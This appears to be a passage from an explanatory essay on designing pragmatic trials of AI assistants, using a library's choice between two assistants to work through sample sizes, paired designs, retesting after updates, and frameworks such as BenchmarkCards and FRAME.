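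Measuring what the visitor believes is a compromise. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the difficulty of balancing outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to a model against outcomes that matter more to patients but have many other causes. A false statement on the screen is easy to attribute to the assistant, but the visitor may not believe it. A missed deadline matters most, but it can have other causes. The visitor's belief is easier to attribute to the assistant than a missed deadline, and it matters more than what the screen shows. Measuring it interferes slightly with ordinary use, since people who know they must write an answer down may read more carefully.

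Secondary outcomes include false statements in the answers, unanswered questions, time taken, whether the visitor opened a source or went on to ask a librarian, and visitor satisfaction. Jardine argues in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* that library users also judge the service by the librarian's attitude and interest. But a pleasant manner can make a false answer more convincing, so satisfaction should not decide the contract.

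Visitors will know whether they are using an assistant, but the graders need not. Graders see only the question and the visitor's sentence, not the conversation, and they come from another library because the staff here would be grading their own rivals. *Reducing the confusion and controversies around pragmatic trials* (Thabane, Kaczorowski and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar safeguard in a Canadian trial of blood-pressure sessions for older people in 39 communities. Everyone knew who was getting the programme, so the investigators took hospital admissions from administrative databases instead of asking participants. Another grader rechecks a random sample of verdicts, including "true" ones, so that the library can correct for grading mistakes.

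The analysis keeps all visitors in the group the computer assigned them to, including those who gave up. Two weeks later, the library messages visitors to ask whether they acted on the answer and have since found it to be wrong. The library has no databases like those the Canadian investigators used to follow everyone, and many people will not reply, so this follow-up can only be a secondary outcome.

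### How many visitors the library needs

Suppose A leaves visitors with a false belief after 4 percent of questions and B after 5 percent. If the answers are independent, the number needed for each assistant is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0475)/0.0001, or about 6,740.

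Answers from the same visitor are correlated, because a careless reader may misread several of them. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per visitor and ρ is the correlation between them. With six answers per visitor and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5, and the test requires about 10,110 answers from 1,685 visitors for each assistant.

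The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and a small pilot should check it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit computer code, reports design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 with 13 repetitions of each task, which implies correlations between about 0.12 and 0.95. Repetitions of one task are more alike than different questions from one person. But the researchers planned the number of repetitions without calculating how many tasks they needed, and the library could make the same mistake by planning the number of answers without calculating how many visitors it needs.

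Giving both assistants the same questions reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard for both and their difficulty cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this paired design. It subtracts a term from the square brackets above:

2*r* √[*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) × *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here *r* is the correlation between the two assistants' errors. If *r* is 0.5, the number of independent questions needed falls from 6,740 to about 3,390. Kotawala found that pairing reduced this number by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard.

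Only the questions that exactly one assistant gets wrong help to compare the two, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for tests of video models. Of the 3,390 questions, there would be about 146 of these, with about 56 that only A gets wrong and 90 that only B gets wrong.

The library can send a visitor's question to both assistants and compare their answers, but it can't compare how the answers affect that visitor's beliefs, because reading one would influence what the visitor thinks of the other. It can also fairly pair only the opening question, since the follow-up questions depend on the first reply. A paired test therefore estimates which assistant makes fewer false statements, but it doesn't measure what visitors come to believe, which is the outcome the library cares about most.

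The library could instead have each visitor use both assistants, randomly sending three of their six questions to A and three to B. Differences between careful and careless readers would then cancel out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used a similar design, in which 101 physicians worked on some cases with AI help and on others without it. The drawback is that visitors carry habits from one assistant to the other. If B shows its sources and A does not, people who have used B may start checking A's answers too.

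| Design | Rates to tell apart | Answers per assistant | Visitors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per visitor, separate groups | 4% and 5% | 6,740 | 13,480 |
| Six questions per visitor, separate groups | 4% and 5% | 10,110 | 3,370 |
| Six questions per visitor, three to each assistant | 4% and 5% | 6,070 | 2,020 |
| Same questions to both assistants, no measure of beliefs | 4% and 5% | 5,090 | 850 |
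| Six questions per visitor, separate groups | 4% and 6% | 2,790 | 930 |

The last four rows assume a correlation of 0.1 within each visitor, and the paired row also assumes that *r* is 0.5. None of them includes the group that gets the existing service. About 140 visitors in that group would be enough to tell 4 percent from 8, but detecting a smaller difference between the assistants and the staff would require more.

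A sensible plan combines the last two rows. The library runs a randomised trial large enough to detect a difference of two points in false beliefs, which requires about 1,070 visitors, including those assigned to the existing service. These visitors would ask about 6,400 questions, more than the 5,090 needed for the paired test, so the library can also put their opening questions to both assistants. This would give it a fairly precise comparison of false statements and a rougher one of false beliefs. If the two results conflict, the library should look at how visitors used the answers before signing a contract.

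### Retesting after updates

The library should retest when a supplier announces a new model, and every month in case of unannounced changes. Each retest needs about 550 independent questions to detect a rise in false answers from 4 to 8 percent. But twelve monthly tests, each at the 5 percent significance level, have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by twelve brings that chance below 5 percent but raises the number of questions needed to about 960 a month.

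Other statistical methods let a tester look at the results at any time, but they require a larger difference. When Kotawala applied one to a leaderboard, the threshold that a difference had to pass roughly doubled. Whichever method the library uses, its contract should say what happens after a failed retest, for example that the supplier must restore the old version or let the library cancel.

### Which changes to make first

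Few organisations will make all of these changes, so they are ranked below by priority. The ranking is a judgement that weighs the evidence for each change against its cost.

| Change | Evidence that it alters the result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report right, wrong and missing answers as shares of all questions | Conclusive, because it follows from arithmetic | Almost none |
| 2. Test the product at its default settings, with its usual tools | Strong, from developers and outside testers | Low |
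| 3. Report error bars and paired differences | Strong | Almost none |
| 4. Check the grader against experts | Strong when errors are rare | Moderate |
| 5. Sample questions from use, or reweight to match it | Strong in principle, but few people have measured a profile | Moderate, plus consent |
| 6. Keep users' wording and follow-up questions | Strong for reasoning tasks, weaker for plain facts | Moderate |
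| 7. Measure what users conclude | Strong in health, thin elsewhere | High |
| 8. Follow what happens to users later | Weak, because the trials were too small | Very high |

In health care, Raman and colleagues roughly estimated the effects of some of these changes. They started from the British trial, in which models working alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own wording lowered the figure to 83 percent, and moving from one message to a conversation lowered it to 64. It fell to 34 percent when users drew their own conclusions. In a plainer account for general readers, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) attribute those last 30 points entirely to whether patients follow the model, although the figure is only what was left after the first two drops.

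By these figures, measuring users' conclusions matters more than either of the other changes. It ranks seventh here because it costs much more and because the figures come from a single trial about illness. Users have more to misinterpret in an answer about illness than in one about when a museum opens.

The owner of an existing benchmark can make the first and third changes in an afternoon, without writing new questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting every score with its standard error and the number of questions. The standard error must account for any grouping of questions, such as several about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Miller also recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example where questions range evenly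 from impossible to easy, a second attempt at each question reduces the variance by a third. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also adds noise.

Miller warns against reducing noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies, because this changes the model's behaviour. In a pragmatic test, it would also mean not using the product's default temperature.

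Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does most of these calculations. This Python library handles grouped questions, multiple comparisons and sample sizes. Users still need to know what a calculator assumes. In one of Kotawala's examples, the correct number of shared questions was 1,028, but three of five common tools and formulas led to 515 if the user then applied a standard adjustment for pairing.

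Benchmark owners can also design their software to discourage conclusions that the data don't support. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, fixes its hypotheses in advance and tests them only on large pooled sets. If a category has fewer than 25 pairs of questions, the program reports "insufficient sample" and an interval instead of naming a winner.

### The case against pragmatic tests

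Library visitors ask about divorce, debt and illness, and some will not want a grader to read their questions. The library can let them withdraw single questions, remove names before grading and delete the conversations afterwards. But withdrawals remove the most sensitive questions from the sample. If visitors withhold one question in ten and the false-belief rate for the rest is 4 percent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.6 to 13.6 percent. Invented scenarios could cover the missing subjects, but they would be less realistic.

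Expense is harder to assess because medical researchers disagree about it. *Which design to evaluate complex interventions?* calls pragmatic trials expensive and difficult to carry out, while *The time is now*, an article about trials during pandemics, calls them substantially cheaper than traditional ones. Both can be right, since a pragmatic trial may cost less per participant but need more participants. Medical trials in general are not cheap, and *Tolerating bad health research* uses estimates of £2,987 per participant for one British public programme and $41,413 for trials that supported the approval of new drugs in the United States.

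A trial of an AI assistant needs no drugs or hospital beds, and running it inside an existing service removes much of the cost. *The clinically-integrated randomized trial* proposes making medical trials nearly indistinguishable from ordinary care, so that adding another patient costs almost nothing. Recruiting from a standing group of volunteers also saves money. *Benefits and challenges of using the cohort multiple randomised controlled trial design* reports that a British trial of a depression treatment recruited from an existing health survey for £26.50 a person.

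For the library, grading would probably be the largest expense. The combined plan produces about 6,400 written beliefs and 10,180 paired answers, and grading them at five minutes each would take nearly 1,400 hours. But graders can skip most of the pairs. If A and B give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair doesn't show which is better. If they differ materially on 15 percent of questions, graders need to check only about 1,530 of the paired answers. The total then falls to about 660 hours, plus the time to grade a sample of the matching pairs to estimate how often both are wrong.

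A more serious objection is that pragmatic trials are noisy. Singer and Vincent (2026), in *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, blame pragmatic design for the failure of many trials to find an effect. They discuss three trials that compared target blood pressures in nearly 4,000 patients. Ordinary ward staff adjusted the drugs, none of the trials came close to its targets, and in two of them patients' pressures varied so much that the groups were not clearly separated. They also argue that enrolling tens of thousands of patients does not help if a treatment benefits some people and harms others.

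The same could happen in the library. Suppose A misleads experienced users after 2 percent of questions and everyone else after 8 percent, while B misleads both groups after 5 percent. If half the visitors are experienced, both assistants average 5 percent, and no sample size will separate those averages. That result is correct for a library that must buy one product for everyone, but it hides which assistant is better for each group. *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments* suggests choosing important subgroups in advance and enrolling enough people in each. This multiplies the cost, so the library could afford it for one or two subgroups at most.

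Thabane and colleagues reply to such criticism that patients do skip treatment and drop out of care, so a trial must allow this to find out whether a treatment works in practice. This is a good answer when the question is whether to offer a treatment under current conditions. It is less convincing when the people running the service could easily improve how they deliver it, as Singer and Vincent want hospitals to do.

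Pragmatic tests are also hard to repeat exactly, because web pages change, visitors leave and developers update the product. An exact repeat isn't necessary, because a second random sample from the same population should give a similar rate, within the margins of error, even though it contains different questions. If it doesn't, the library needs to find out whether the assistant or the questions changed. Running a few hundred stored questions with stable answers alongside each new sample would help distinguish the two.

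The hardest objection to answer is that pragmatic tests are slow. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports on a Google assistant that helps patients prepare for medical appointments. The study ran from 19 November 2025 to 15 May 2026, and the results came out in October. OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between the end of the study and its publication.

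A partial remedy is to measure separately how often the assistant gives false answers and how often visitors believe them, because the rate of false answers is likely to change faster. Suppose the trial finds that A answers 6 percent of questions falsely and that visitors believe 70 percent of those false answers, so 4.2 percent of questions end in a false belief. If a quick test then shows that an update has lowered false answers to 4 percent, the library can apply the same 70 percent and predict a rate of 2.8 percent without a new trial. The prediction fails if the new version's mistakes are more plausible or its interface presents sources differently, so the library still has to repeat the full trial occasionally.

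### When a controlled test is better

A pragmatic trial can show that an assistant misleads people without showing why. The supplier needs to know whether the search tool found a bad page, the model misread a good one or the visitor misunderstood a correct answer. Singer and Vincent suggest adding detailed explanatory measurements on a subset of patients, and the library can do the same with a random sample of conversations. An explanatory test is the right kind for fixing faults, so the supplier can then rerun the failed questions with search off, with a different page or with clearer wording, changing one thing at a time.

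Thabane and colleagues point out that when a pragmatic trial finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether the treatment was worthless or was good but used by too few people, so they recommend such trials mainly for treatments that have already worked under controlled conditions. The library can follow this advice at little cost by having staff put 300 clearly worded questions to each assistant, with search on and the best settings, before it invites any visitors. An assistant that often fails under these conditions isn't worth testing in a pragmatic trial.

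Controlled tests are also better for finding rare, severe failures. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines once in 10,000 questions. The largest trial in the table collects 10,110 answers from each assistant and would still have about a 36 percent chance of missing the problem. Testers can instead write thousands of questions about dangerous doses and drug combinations. The results will show how the assistant fails on such questions, though not how often visitors would encounter the failure. Neither kind of test reliably finds a rare failure that nobody has anticipated, so the library also needs an easy way for visitors to report errors.

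Most studies will mix pragmatic features with features suited to measuring efficacy. Checkley, Hossen and colleagues (2022), in *Facing the Realities of Pragmatic Design Choices in Environmental Health Studies*, asked investigators to rate their own trial of cleaner cooking stoves on PRECIS-2. They had designed the trial to measure efficacy, but the 35 who replied gave it an average score of 3.2, slightly on the pragmatic side. It provided free fuel and frequent reminders, as an efficacy trial might, but it measured outcomes that mattered directly to the families, such as birth weight.

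### BenchmarkCards

The library can learn more from other people's tests if the designers state their assumptions. In May 2026, Raman and colleagues proposed BenchmarkCards for this purpose. A benchmark's designers fill in one half of the card once. Anyone considering using the results fills in the other half, noting whether each assumption holds in their own setting. The table applies the questions from the published BenchmarkCards example to a typical closed-book test and the library.

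| Question on the card | Closed-book test | Does this hold in the library? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Measuring the facts a model retains | No, the library wants answers from a product that searches |
| Who wrote the examples? | Paid question writers | No, visitors write their own |
| Do the examples contain all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since visitors leave things out |
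| One message or a conversation? | One message | Often not |
| Does the model's output count as the final decision? | Yes | No, the visitor decides what to believe |
| What outcome does the test measure? | Whether a short answer matches the key | Only partly, because visitors may misread or doubt a correct answer |

Raman and colleagues recommend working through the card in stages. The user of a benchmark first compares the card with the intended setting, then collects a sample of real conversations and measures how much performance drops. The user decides only after these steps which assumptions about people's behaviour are important enough to justify a trial.

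Raman and colleagues answer the objection that such testing costs too much by saying that checking the conversational assumptions needs only a few samples. They are about right for large effects. Detecting the drop from 95 to 83 percent, for example, would take about 100 independent cases with each kind of wording. A few samples would not be enough to distinguish 4 percent from 5 percent.

The six questions in the published example also leave out the model version, whether search was on, how abstentions are scored and how often the grader is wrong, all of which strongly affect a measured error rate. A card for truthfulness tests should add these. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions. They suggest that conferences require a card with each new benchmark, which would produce enough cards to study whether they do.

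### FRAME

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to run large trials that many organisations can share. Schwartz and Waters set out the plan in *Real-World AI Evaluation* in March 2026. They complain that a figure such as an "11 percent hallucination rate" rarely comes with an explanation of what the 11 percent is a share of, for whom and under what conditions. They also want evaluators to find out whether people notice a false answer, correct it or pass it on.

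The plan has two parts, a "testing sandbox" and a "metrics hub". In the sandbox, thousands of people work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI products, and report where they changed an answer, worked around a problem or gave up. A script runs the same tasks without people, to show how the product performs under ideal conditions. Comparing the two would measure how much worse a product performs when people use it, much as the British health trial did. The metrics hub turns the results into indicators, such as how much rework people had to do, and publishes some of them regularly.

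FRAME could solve several of the library's problems. It would recruit and maintain the panels, so each library would not have to, and regular rounds would suit products that change every few months. Organisations would pay to have their own uses tested, but the university's policies would govern the methods and publication. To protect privacy, FRAME would recreate an organisation's work with invented scenarios and suitable panels, such as nurses or civil servants, rather than use the organisation's own data.

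That last choice means panel members would not bring their own questions, which was also a weakness of the British trial. The library could reduce this problem by giving FRAME a list of the subjects its visitors ask about, and by comparing a few panel results with results from its own visitors.

FRAME is still mostly a plan. The March paper contains no trial results and leaves the exact formulas for its indicators until later. Virginia State University's *FRAME* page describes the same two components and invites members and partners. Until such a service has results, organisations have to design their own tests. In August 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft guide with a four-stage method for building customised evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
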